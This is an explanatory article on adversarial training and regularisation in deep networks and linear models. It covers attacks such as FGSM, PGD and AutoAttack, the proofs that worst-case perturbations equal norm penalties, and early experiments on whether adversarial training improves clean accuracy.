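# Adversarial robustness and regularisation in deep networks: theory and experiments

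## What adversarial training and regularisation are

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model, usually a neural network, harder to fool. Ordinary training adjusts a neural network's many numerical parameters, called weights, until it answers correctly on a set of examples. Adversarial training does the same on examples that an algorithm has first altered, within a fixed limit, to make the network fail. Regularisation, an older idea from statistics, is anything in training that favours simpler or smoother solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Since 2014 researchers have asked whether adversarial training is itself a kind of regularisation, and whether the usual kinds of regularisation make a network harder or easier to fool.

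### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. The best-known one, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), began as a photograph of a panda, which the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers shifted the pixel values up or down by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. A person sees no difference, but GoogLeNet labelled the new image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The effect can survive printing. In an example from OpenAI, a classifier still read an altered picture of a washer as a safe after someone had printed it on ordinary paper and photographed the printout with a smartphone.

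### Ordinary and adversarial training as formulas

Write $x_i$ for an input, $y_i$ for its correct label and $\theta$ for the network's weights. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Ordinary training looks for the weights with the smallest average loss over $n$ training examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

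Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the sum. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta_i$ to each input and chooses the one that hurts most:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

$\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest alteration the attacker may make. When $\varepsilon = 0$, the attacker can change nothing and the formula reduces to ordinary training. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this min-max objective central to research on robust networks and traced its form to the statistician Abraham Wald's work of the 1930s and 1940s.

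Training alternates between the two halves of the formula. An attack algorithm searches for damaging perturbations of a small batch of examples against the current network, and the weights then take one gradient step on the altered batch. Danskin's theorem guarantees that this step is in a direction that reduces the worst-case loss, provided that the loss is continuously differentiable and the attack has found the true maximum. Deep networks generally meet neither condition, so the case for the method is experimental. Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case training loss fell steadily on both image datasets they tried.

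Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the finished network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget.

### Norms and dual norms

The double bars in the formula stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a list of numbers. For the list (3, −4), the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, 7; the L2 norm is the straight-line length, √(9 + 16) = 5; and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute value, 4. Image research mostly uses L∞ budgets, under which no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the usual budget is 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs).

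The harm an attacker can do with a given budget depends on the choice of norm. Suppose a model computes $3x_1 - 4x_2$ and the attacker has an L∞ budget of 0.1. The best attack raises $x_1$ by 0.1 and lowers $x_2$ by 0.1, which raises the output by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. This is the budget times the L1 norm of the weights (3, −4), because L1 is the dual norm of L∞. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) defines the dual norm of a weight vector $\beta$ as the largest value of $|\beta^\top x|$ over all $x$ whose original norm is at most 1.

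| Norm limiting the perturbation | Dual norm, applied to the weights (3, −4) | Largest change in output for a budget of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | L1 = 7 | 0.7 |
| L2 | L2 = 5 | 0.5 |
| L1 | L∞ = 4 | 0.4 |

The same arithmetic explains why tiny changes can do so much damage. If a linear model has $n$ inputs and its weights have average absolute value $m$, an L∞ attacker can move the output by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs while the change to each input stays fixed. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by up to 8/255 can shift the output by about 96 times the average weight size. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, whereas the common guess at the time was that extreme nonlinearity was to blame.

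### How researchers attack a network

The 2014 paper introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every input value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

If the loss were a linear function of the input, no L∞ attack could do better than a single step that uses the full budget in the direction of the gradient's sign. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient at each one, and moves the result back inside the budget whenever it leaves. It usually starts from a random point inside the budget.

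A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy. At the same perturbation budget, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty. Training against a weak attack can also give misleading results. When they trained networks on FGSM examples with a large budget, the networks became robust to that narrow set of perturbations but not to PGD. They also objected to an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.7$ after testing only with FGSM. An attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guess.

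PGD can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant leaves its decisions unchanged but pushes its confidence so close to 100% that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Defences that hide or distort gradients, by design or by accident, were common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a single leading conference and found that seven relied on this effect.

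To address this problem, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, so that people testing a defence have nothing to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of which uses a loss that does not change when the model's scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. On one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 79.67% under the self-adjusting PGD with the usual loss and 40.22% under the four attacks together.

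Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with deterministic defences. All but one scored below the robust accuracy reported in their own papers, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points and 8 by more than 30. The largest fall on CIFAR-10 was from 66.9% to 26.93%. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it finds every adversarial example. As of September 2026 it was still the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference leaderboard, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Robust accuracies from before 2020 mostly come from weaker tests and are probably somewhat too high.

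### Regularisation, explicit and implicit

A network with enough weights can memorise its training examples and still do badly on new inputs, a failure called overfitting. The classical remedy is to add a penalty on the size of the weights to the loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda R(\theta)$$

Here $R$ measures the size of the weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $R$ is the L1 norm, many weights end at exactly zero. Linear regression with this penalty is called the lasso. If $R$ is the squared L2 norm, all the weights shrink but few reach zero, and linear regression with this penalty is called ridge regression. The gradient of the squared L2 penalty is $2\lambda\theta$, so a step of plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies the weights by $1 - 2\eta\lambda$ and then takes the usual gradient step on the original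 loss. Shrinking the weights by a constant factor at each step is called weight decay.

Other explicit methods do not change the loss. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step, so that no unit can depend too heavily on a few others. Early stopping ends training when the error on held-out examples no longer improves. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a type of network called maxout on MNIST. The original maxout training stopped after 100 passes through the data without improvement. In their adversarial training, the error on ordinary held-out examples was nearly flat, so they based early stopping on the error on adversarially altered held-out examples instead. When to stop matters a great deal in adversarial training because of an effect called robust overfitting, which is covered in a separate case below.

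Regularisation methods are designed to improve accuracy on ordinary new inputs, which does not necessarily improve accuracy on adversarially altered ones. Goodfellow and colleagues found that dropout, pretraining and averaging over several models gave no significant protection. An ensemble of twelve networks misclassified 91.1% of FGSM examples on MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.25.

Regularisation can also happen without anyone adding it. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, notes that many network designs can reach zero training error on the same task, and that a larger network that fits the data perfectly often does better on new inputs than a smaller one that also fits. The training data alone cannot explain which of the many perfect fits training reaches. This depends partly on the training algorithm, whose tendency to reach some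 solutions rather than others is called its implicit bias.

Gradient descent can have a regularising effect even when the loss contains no penalty. Suppose a linear model with two weights learns that the input (1, 2) should give the output 5. The weights (1, 2) fit perfectly, as do (0, 2.5) and infinitely many others. Gradient descent on the squared error, started from zero, moves the weights only along the direction of the input, so it ends at (1, 2), the perfect fit with the smallest L2 norm. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar result from earlier work on linear classifiers, where gradient descent without a penalty behaves like training with an L2 penalty that fades towards zero as training goes on. On that account, stopping early amounts to keeping some of the penalty.

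### Three meanings of "adversarial training is a regulariser"

The claim that adversarial training is a form of regularisation can mean that the adversarial objective equals the ordinary loss plus some penalty, which has to be proved. For linear regression, Ribeiro and colleagues establish conditions under which adversarial training has the same solution as the lasso or ridge regression. Work on two-class classifiers has found a different penalty, which measures a kind of length of the decision boundary, the border in input space where the model's answer changes. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) analyses this penalty further.

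Calling adversarial training a regulariser can also mean that it improves clean test accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues called it "an effective regularizer" in this sense. They trained on an equal mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM examples, and the clean error of a dropout network on MNIST fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. Later experience with larger perturbation budgets and harder images suggests that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. In four benchmark settings, the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained models was on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower.

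People also call adversarial training a regulariser in a looser sense, meaning that it selects a simpler function. Whether it does depends on the measure of simplicity, because small weights, a small Lipschitz constant (the most a function's output can change per unit change in its input) and a short decision boundary need not go together. Mądry and colleagues give a reason to doubt the claim. A straight line may separate two groups of points yet cut through the small squares of perturbed inputs allowed around them under an L∞ budget, so a boundary that avoids every square has to bend. Consistent with this, robust networks in their experiments needed far more capacity than ordinary ones, and small networks that could learn an accurate classifier in ordinary training predicted one class for every input when trained against PGD.

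None of these claims implies the others. An exact penalty can be too strong and lower clean accuracy, as an ordinary L2 penalty can. Clean accuracy can also rise for reasons that have little to do with simplicity, such as altered examples acting as extra training data.

Many researchers combine adversarial training with a penalty on the weights, minimising the worst-case loss plus $\lambda$ times the penalty. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) notes that adversarial training is more sensitive than ordinary training to the amount of weight decay. There is probably no general answer to whether weight penalties raise or lower robustness, as the model with two weights illustrates. Against an L∞ budget of 0.1, the solution (1, 2) can be off by 0.3 and the solution (0, 2.5) by only 0.25, so preferring a small L2 norm selects the less robust one. Against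 an L2 budget of 0.1 the order reverses, with errors of about 0.22 and 0.25.

The following nine cases test the three claims and address the question about weight penalties, in settings from linear models to deep networks.

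## Linear models, where a worst-case perturbation can equal a norm penalty

In a linear model, the attacker's best perturbation has a closed-form solution, which removes the inner maximum from adversarial training. The remaining objective looks like ordinary training with a penalty on the weights, but whether the two are equivalent depends on the loss function and on how the attacker may spread the perturbation budget over the training examples.

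### What the worst perturbation costs

A linear model with weights $w$ and offset $b$ gives an input $x$ the score $w^\top x + b$. If the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, the score becomes

$$w^\top(x+\delta)+b = (w^\top x + b) + w^\top\delta$$

so the change, $w^\top\delta$, does not depend on the input at all. Every perturbation within the budget is $\varepsilon$ times some $u$ with $\|u\|\le 1$, so by the definition of the dual norm it cannot change the score by more than $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. The attacker can also reach that limit, by choosing the $u$ that gives the largest value and scaling it by $\varepsilon$. Under an L∞ budget this $u$ is the list of the weights' signs. Under an L2 budget it points along $w$, and under an L1 budget it puts everything on the input value with the largest weight. Reversing the sign of $u$ lowers the score by the same amount. Hence

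$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}|w^\top\delta| = \varepsilon\|w\|_*$$

Take a two-class classifier with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and let the margin be $m = y(w^\top x+b)$, which is positive when the classifier is right. The attack lowers the margin to $m-\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. The logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, rises as the margin falls, so its worst case is

$$\log\big(1+e^{-m+\varepsilon\|w\|_*}\big)$$

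In regression, where the model predicts a number, the attacker wants to enlarge the residual $r = y - w^\top x - b$, the gap between the target and the prediction. The worst-case squared loss is

$$\big(|r|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2$$

Ribeiro and colleagues prove a general version for any convex loss that depends on the input only through a linear score and meets a mild continuity condition. The worst perturbation moves the score by exactly $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ up or down, so we can find it by comparing the loss at two scores instead of searching the whole ball of perturbations.

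### Why the penalty fades on confident examples

Neither formula is the usual loss plus a fixed penalty. In the logistic case, the term $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ sits inside the exponential, so its effect depends on the margin. For example, if $w=(0.6,-0.8)$, $b=0$, $x=(1,-1)$ and $y=+1$, the margin is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. With an L∞ budget of 0.1, the best attack changes the input to (0.9, −0.9) and reduces the margin to 1.26. The logistic loss rises from 0.220 to 0.250, an increase of about 0.03. An L1 penalty of the same strength would add 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.14 to the loss.

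Multiplying the weights by 5 leaves every decision unchanged but makes the classifier more confident. The table gives the same calculation for both sets of weights, and for an example at the same point with the opposite label, which the classifier gets wrong.

| Weights | Label | Margin before and after the attack | Rise in logistic loss | Added L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −0.8) | +1 | 1.4 → 1.26 | 0.029 | 0.14 |
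| (3, −4) | +1 | 7 → 6.3 | 0.0009 | 0.7 |
| (0.6, −0.8) | −1 | −1.4 → −1.54 | 0.114 | 0.14 |
| (3, −4) | −1 | −7 → −7.7 | 0.6995 | 0.7 |

The slope of the logistic loss explains these numbers. At margin $m$ the loss rises by about $1/(1+e^{m})$ for each unit of margin lost. This rate is 0.20 at a margin of 1.4, 0.0009 at a margin of 7 and 0.999 at a margin of −7. Larger weights let the attacker move the margin five times as far, but they also make the loss on the correctly classified example more than 200 times less sensitive to the margin. On the misclassified example the loss is almost a straight line, so the attack raises it by nearly as much as the penalty does. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* drew this contrast in 2014 and then compared the two methods in experiments, which a later case covers.

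Larger weights make the penalty fade only on examples that the attacker cannot push across the decision boundary. The distance from a correctly classified example to the boundary, in the norm that limits the attacker, is $m/\|w\|_*$. In the example, this distance is 1.4/1.4 = 1, ten times the budget. If it were 0.05, the margin would be 0.07, the attack would reduce it to −0.07, and larger weights would increase the worst-case loss.

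The squared loss behaves differently. Multiplying out the worst case gives

$$\big(|r|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2 = r^2 + 2\varepsilon|r|\,\|w\|_* + \varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$$

With $\varepsilon\|w\|_*=0.14$ as before, the attack adds 0.58 to the loss of an example with a residual of 2, 0.16 at a residual of 0.5 and 0.02 at a residual of zero. The penalty is smaller on examples that the model fits well but never zero, because perturbing the input changes even a perfect prediction.

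### Budgets that produce an exact penalty

The attack adds the same amount to the loss on every example only if the loss rises at a constant rate with the error. The absolute error $|r|$ does, and its worst case is exactly $|r|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. Over $n$ examples, adversarial training with this loss is therefore ordinary training plus the penalty $n\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. Other losses can also give an exact penalty if the examples share one perturbation budget instead of having one each.

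Arrange the training inputs in a matrix $X$ with one row per example and one column per feature. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, let the attacker alter each column by a list of numbers with L2 norm at most $c$. As the loss they took the L2 norm of the vector of residuals, without squaring it. For every choice of weights,

$$\max_{\Delta}\|y-(X+\Delta)w\|_2 = \|y-Xw\|_2 + c\|w\|_1$$

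The proof has two steps. First, altering column $j$ shifts the residual vector by at most $c|w_j|$, so altering all the columns lengthens it by at most $c\|w\|_1$. Second, the attacker can reach this limit by altering every column along the direction of the residual vector, with signs chosen so that each change lengthens it. Suppose that two training examples have residuals 0.3 and 0.4, so the residual vector has length 0.5, and that the weights are again (0.6, −0.8). With $c=0.1$, the attack increases the residuals to 0.384 and 0.512 and the length to 0.64. The length increases by $c\|w\|_1 = 0.14$ whatever the residuals are.

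Statisticians call the right-hand side the square-root lasso. The ordinary lasso squares the residual norm, which changes the strength of the penalty but not the family of solutions, as *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) restates. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the square-root lasso with penalty strength $c$ has the same solution as the ordinary lasso with penalty strength $2c\|r\|_2$, where $r$ is the residual vector at that solution.

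Xu and colleagues also use the attack to explain why the lasso sets many weights to exactly zero. In their account, a feature keeps a nonzero weight only if it stays relevant under every perturbation the budget allows.

Ridge regression comes from a different constraint. If the attacker may alter the whole matrix, but the Frobenius norm of the alteration (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most $c$, the worst-case loss is $\|y-Xw\|_2 + c\|w\|_2$. This is an unsquared version of ridge regression, with the same family of solutions. An attacker with one limit for each feature and another for the whole matrix produces both the lasso and ridge penalties, a combination called the elastic net.

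For classification the main result concerns support vector machines. These minimise the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-m)$, plus a penalty on the size of the weights. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, gave the attacker a total budget $c$ for all the examples together, $\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c$, and proved that

$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\;\sum_{i}\max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w^\top(x_i+\delta_i)+b)\big) = \sum_{i}\max(0,1-m_i) + c\|w\|_*$$

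Moving an example by $\|\delta_i\|$ raises its hinge loss by at most $\|\delta_i\|\,\|w\|_*$, so the total rise is at most $c\|w\|_*$. The attacker can reach this limit by spending the whole budget on one example whose hinge loss is already positive, such as a misclassified one. The theorem therefore assumes that the training data are not separable, meaning that every linear classifier gets at least one training example wrong. If the data are separable, $c\|w\|_*$ is only an upper limit. For example, a small attack cannot increase the hinge loss of a classifier whose margins are all far above 1, but the penalty is still $c\|w\|_*$.

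It is just as important that all the examples share one total budget, $c$. The smallest set of separate budgets that covers the same attacks gives each example a budget of $c$, so the total disturbance can reach $nc$. Xu and colleagues call the result overly conservative, since the equivalent penalty could be up to $n$ times larger. Their theorem does not describe standard adversarial training, which gives each example its own budget.

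Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, tested whether the pairing of norms matters in practice. They trained support vector machines with five different penalties on 500 examples from each of two datasets, one of spam emails and one of PDF files containing malware, and then altered a growing number of features. Attackers in these settings want to change few words or keywords, which corresponds to an L1 budget, whose dual norm is L∞. Performance declined most gradually with the L∞ penalty. These attacks altered individual test examples, so the experiment supports the choice of norm more than the exact theorem.

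### Budgets on the whole distribution

A shared budget can also produce an exact penalty for the logistic loss. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) considers an attacker who may replace the training data with any distribution within Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of it, without changing labels. For linear classification with the logistic loss, the worst average loss is the ordinary average plus $\rho\|w\|_*$. The same argument does not yield the squared norm used in ordinary weight decay.

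In the worked example, an L∞ budget of 0.1 for the single input raised its logistic loss by 0.03, less than the full L1 penalty of 0.14. The attacker can raise the loss further by splitting the input's probability and spending the same average budget unevenly. Moving 1% of the probability by 10 units in each coordinate changes the margin of that part from 1.4 to −12.6 and its loss to about 12.6, which raises the average loss by 0.124. With the average budget fixed, the rise approaches 0.14 as the attacker moves a smaller share further. This requires moving a few inputs very far, so they are no longer adversarial examples in the usual sense of slightly altered inputs.

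*Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) restricts the transport so that the attacker cannot change the scores that earlier models assign to an input. For logistic and hinge loss, the exact penalty then measures how far the new weights are from a combination of the earlier models' weights. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) studies the connection for regression. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) reports that the exact form generally fails for nonparametric models, and instead relates the worst case to the Lipschitz constant of the loss.

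### Where the equivalence fails

Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, worked out when the worst-case loss in linear regression exactly equals a norm of the residuals plus a norm of the weights. They showed that some penalty always gives an upper bound. If the attacker has a separate budget for each example, the bound is exact for every set of residuals and every $w$ when the loss is the sum of absolute errors or the largest absolute error, but not when it is any $\ell_p$ norm in between, including the L2 norm behind least squares.

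| Attacker's budget | Loss | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ for each example | Sum of absolute errors | Loss $+\;n\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ |
| $\varepsilon$ for each example | Largest absolute error | Loss $+\;\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ |
| $\varepsilon$ for each example | L2 norm of the residuals | Not a fixed penalty |
| $c$ for each feature column, in L2 | L2 norm of the residuals | Loss $+\;c\|w\|_1$ |
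| $c$ for the whole matrix, in Frobenius norm | L2 norm of the residuals | Loss $+\;c\|w\|_2$ |

For the two training examples with residuals 0.3 and 0.4, an attacker who may change every entry of the data matrix by 0.1 can increase both residuals by 0.14, to 0.44 and 0.54. The length of the residual vector then rises from 0.5 to 0.697, an increase of 0.197, compared with 0.14 under the column attack. Bertsimas and Copenhaver prove that for $n$ examples the increase lies between $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ and $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, here between 0.14 and 0.198. It is close to the upper limit when the residuals are similar in size and to the lower limit when a single residual dominates. With 10,000 examples, the upper limit is 100 times the lower one.

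Bertsimas and Copenhaver built examples in which no penalty strength reproduces the robust solution and no perturbation budget reproduces the penalised one, so the two methods can lead to structurally different models.

### Adversarial training beside lasso, ridge and interpolation

Standard adversarial training with squared loss is not exactly equivalent to a norm penalty, because each example has its own perturbation budget. Ribeiro and colleagues compared its solutions with those of familiar methods and found that how closely they match depends on whether the budget is large, intermediate or small.

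For a large enough budget, the best model has all its weights at zero. In a model without an offset, this happens exactly when $\varepsilon \ge \|X^\top y\|/\|y\|_1$, where the numerator uses the norm that limits the attacker. Ridge regression, by contrast, never sets all the weights to zero at a finite penalty strength.

At intermediate budgets adversarial training can coincide with lasso or ridge regression. Averaged over the examples, the worst-case squared loss is

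$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i^2 + 2\varepsilon\|w\|_*\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_i|r_i| + \varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$$

The obstacle is the middle term, whose strength depends on the average absolute residual. Ribeiro and colleagues give conditions under which this average is constant:

- All the targets $y_i$ are positive or zero.
- Every feature has mean zero over the training set.
- The weights are small enough that $\|w\|_*\le |y_i|/\|x_i\|$ for every example.

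The bound on the weights ensures that no prediction exceeds its target, so $|r_i| = y_i - w^\top x_i$. Because the features have mean zero, these absolute residuals average to the mean target $\bar y$. The objective then equals the mean squared error plus $(\varepsilon\|w\|_* + \bar y)^2$, up to a constant. This penalty grows with $\|w\|_*$ alone, so an L∞ budget gives a lasso solution and an L2 budget gives a ridge solution. There is no closed formula for converting the budget into the penalty strength.

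Adversarial training and norm penalties can give similar solutions even when these restrictive conditions do not hold. Ribeiro and colleagues show that the solutions approximately agree when the features have mean zero and a symmetric distribution. On a standard dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten features each, they traced how each weight changes as the budget or the penalty varies. The traces for L∞ adversarial training and the lasso were almost indistinguishable.

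Small budgets matter most when there are more features than examples, as in most deep networks. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, when the rows of $X$ are linearly independent, adversarial training yields the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm if and only if the budget is at or below a threshold computable from the data.

For the earlier model with two weights, trained to give 5 on the input (1, 2), adversarial training under an L∞ budget minimises $|5-w_1-2w_2| + \varepsilon(|w_1|+|w_2|)$. Each unit of $w_2$ reduces the error by 2 and adds $\varepsilon$ to the penalty, so for any budget below 2 the solution is (0, 2.5), which fits perfectly. Under an L2 budget below $\sqrt5\approx2.24$, the solution is (1, 2). Adversarial training selects whichever of these two perfect fits is more robust to the attack used in training, whereas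 plain gradient descent from zero always finds (1, 2). Ridge regression reaches a perfect fit only as its penalty goes to zero, and with a strength of 0.1 it predicts 4.90 instead of 5.

The difference comes from the absolute value in the adversarial loss. Near a perfect fit, the squared error in ridge regression is so flat that fitting the data slightly less closely barely raises it, and the smaller weights this allows always lower the total objective. The adversarial loss has a corner at zero residual, so a small budget cannot move the solution away from a perfect fit. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, Ribeiro and colleagues saw the training error under adversarial training drop abruptly to zero at the predicted threshold, while the training errors of lasso and ridge regression fell gradually.

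An attack on new data raises the root mean squared error of the smallest-norm fit by at most the attacker's budget divided by the threshold, times the square root of the worst-case training error at the threshold. In simulations with independent Gaussian features, the threshold rose with the number of features, which suggests that extra features can make such a model more robust. This protection depends on which norms the fit and the attack use. For the fit with the smallest L2 norm under L∞ attacks, the corresponding bound grows with the square root of the number of features.

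One practical advantage of L∞ adversarial training over the lasso is that its budget can be set without knowing the noise level. The usual guarantee for the lasso requires a penalty above a threshold that grows in proportion to the noise in the targets, which is usually unknown. For L∞ adversarial training, the corresponding minimum budget is $3\|X^\top e\|_\infty/\|e\|_1$, where $e$ is the vector of noise. Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the minimum budget stays the same. The budget doesn't need to change because the middle term of the expanded loss grows with the residuals, so noisier data already lead to a stronger effective penalty. The square-root lasso shares this property. Ribeiro and colleagues tested the rule on a wheat dataset, predicting a plant trait from genes and using random numbers in place of the unknown noise. The result was comparable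 to a lasso tuned by cross-validation.

### Combined penalties and kernel methods

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) replaces the attack in adversarial training with a penalty that approximates it for small budgets. In the linear case, an L∞ budget contributes the L1 norm of the weights and weight decay contributes a multiple of their L2 norm, so the two together act like an elastic net.

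Kernel methods extend the linear theory to curved functions. They fit a linear model to a fixed list of features computed from the input, which may be infinitely long. The norm $\|f\|_{\mathcal H}$ of the fitted function $f$ plays the part of the L2 norm of the weights. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the attacker perturb the features directly. The linear derivation then carries over unchanged, and the worst-case squared loss is

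$$\big(|y-f(x)| + \varepsilon\|f\|_{\mathcal H}\big)^2$$

A real attacker can change only the input, and most perturbations of the features don't correspond to any possible input. The formula is therefore an upper bound on the damage from input attacks that keep the change in the features within the budget. Xu and colleagues had extended their support vector machine theorem to kernels in the same way. They noted that the training data are always separable with a Gaussian kernel, so the penalty, otherwise exact, is an upper bound there too.

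The bound can still be useful. On the Abalone regression dataset, Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues compared their method with kernel ridge regression tuned by cross-validation. Both explained 57% of the variance on clean test data, but under an L2 attack with a budget of 0.1 their method explained 39% and ridge regression 26%. Training with a larger feature budget gave more protection against a strong L∞ attack but reduced the variance explained on clean data to 38%. Their method also beat adversarial training under these stronger attacks. They attribute this to their method's easier optimisation problem, so the comparison partly reflects how well each training procedure solves its own problem.

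Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, perturb the inputs because they consider feature-space bounds often over-conservative. No exact penalty is available for input perturbations, so they approximate the worst case for small budgets by a penalty on the gradient of the function at each training input. To keep the two-class problem convex, they replace the slope of the loss by its largest possible value, which is 1 for the logistic loss. A confident example is therefore penalised as much as a doubtful one with the same gradient, whereas in the worked example the penalty faded with confidence. The method made kernel logistic regression more robust on image datasets, but on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the adversarially trained model had the lowest clean accuracy of the 13 models compared.

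## Does adversarial training improve ordinary accuracy? From MNIST to ImageNet and text

Adversarial training is equivalent to a penalty in a linear model, but that does not tell us whether it makes a deep network more accurate on unaltered inputs. In 2014 it slightly improved accuracy on MNIST, but it reduced accuracy once researchers used stronger attacks on harder images. Later methods produced some gains on ImageNet.

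### MNIST in 2014

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reported the first well-known gain in ordinary accuracy, which came from training on an equal mixture of ordinary and FGSM losses. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy chose the equal weights as a first guess. On MNIST they used a perturbation budget of 0.25, and their maxout network received each image as a list of 784 pixel values, with no information about which pixels are neighbours.

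In the original network, with 240 units per layer and dropout, adversarial training cut clean error from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 test images. A larger network with 1,600 units per layer overfitted slightly with dropout alone, and its error was 1.14%. With adversarial training, four of its five runs ended at 0.77% and the fifth at 0.83%, a mean of 0.782%. On average, that is 36 fewer mistakes than the larger network made with dropout alone, but only 16 fewer than the smaller network made with dropout alone. The best earlier result on this version of MNIST was 0.79%, so adversarial training improved accuracy but did not set a clear record.

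The error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The new network's average confidence on the examples it still misclassified was 81.4%. These figures come from FGSM alone, a weak attack that later work found misleading at large perturbation budgets.

To test whether any change to the images would have worked as well, the researchers trained two more networks on images with random noise. For one, they randomly added or subtracted 0.25 at each pixel. For the other, they drew each pixel's change uniformly from between −0.25 and 0.25. The networks' error rates on FGSM examples were 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as with no defence, and noise did not reproduce the gain in clean accuracy either. Random changes mostly cancel out. If a linear model has 784 weights of equal size $m$, an FGSM step of 0.25 moves its score by 0.25 × 784$m$ = 196$m$, while random signs typically move it by 0.25 ×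 √784$m$ = 7$m$. Noise therefore seldom produces a difficult example. An L1 penalty on the first layer also gave no gain, a comparison that a later case examines.

Nøkland (2015) trained only on FGSM examples in *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient*, with a budget of 0.08 and without dropout or weight decay. A network with two layers of 800 units reached 0.78% error on MNIST, compared with a published 1.40% for an ordinarily trained network of the same size.

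In Nøkland's CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training helped or hurt depending on how the inputs were normalised. When the inputs were first whitened, a transformation that removes correlations between pixels, it reduced the error of a convolutional network, the type that scans an image with small filters, from 14.50% to 13.62%. Dropout alone reduced the error to 12.97%, and the two together reduced it to 12.55%. When Nøkland only shifted and rescaled the inputs, adversarial training raised the error from 15.65% to 17.09%.

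### Perturbing the hidden layers

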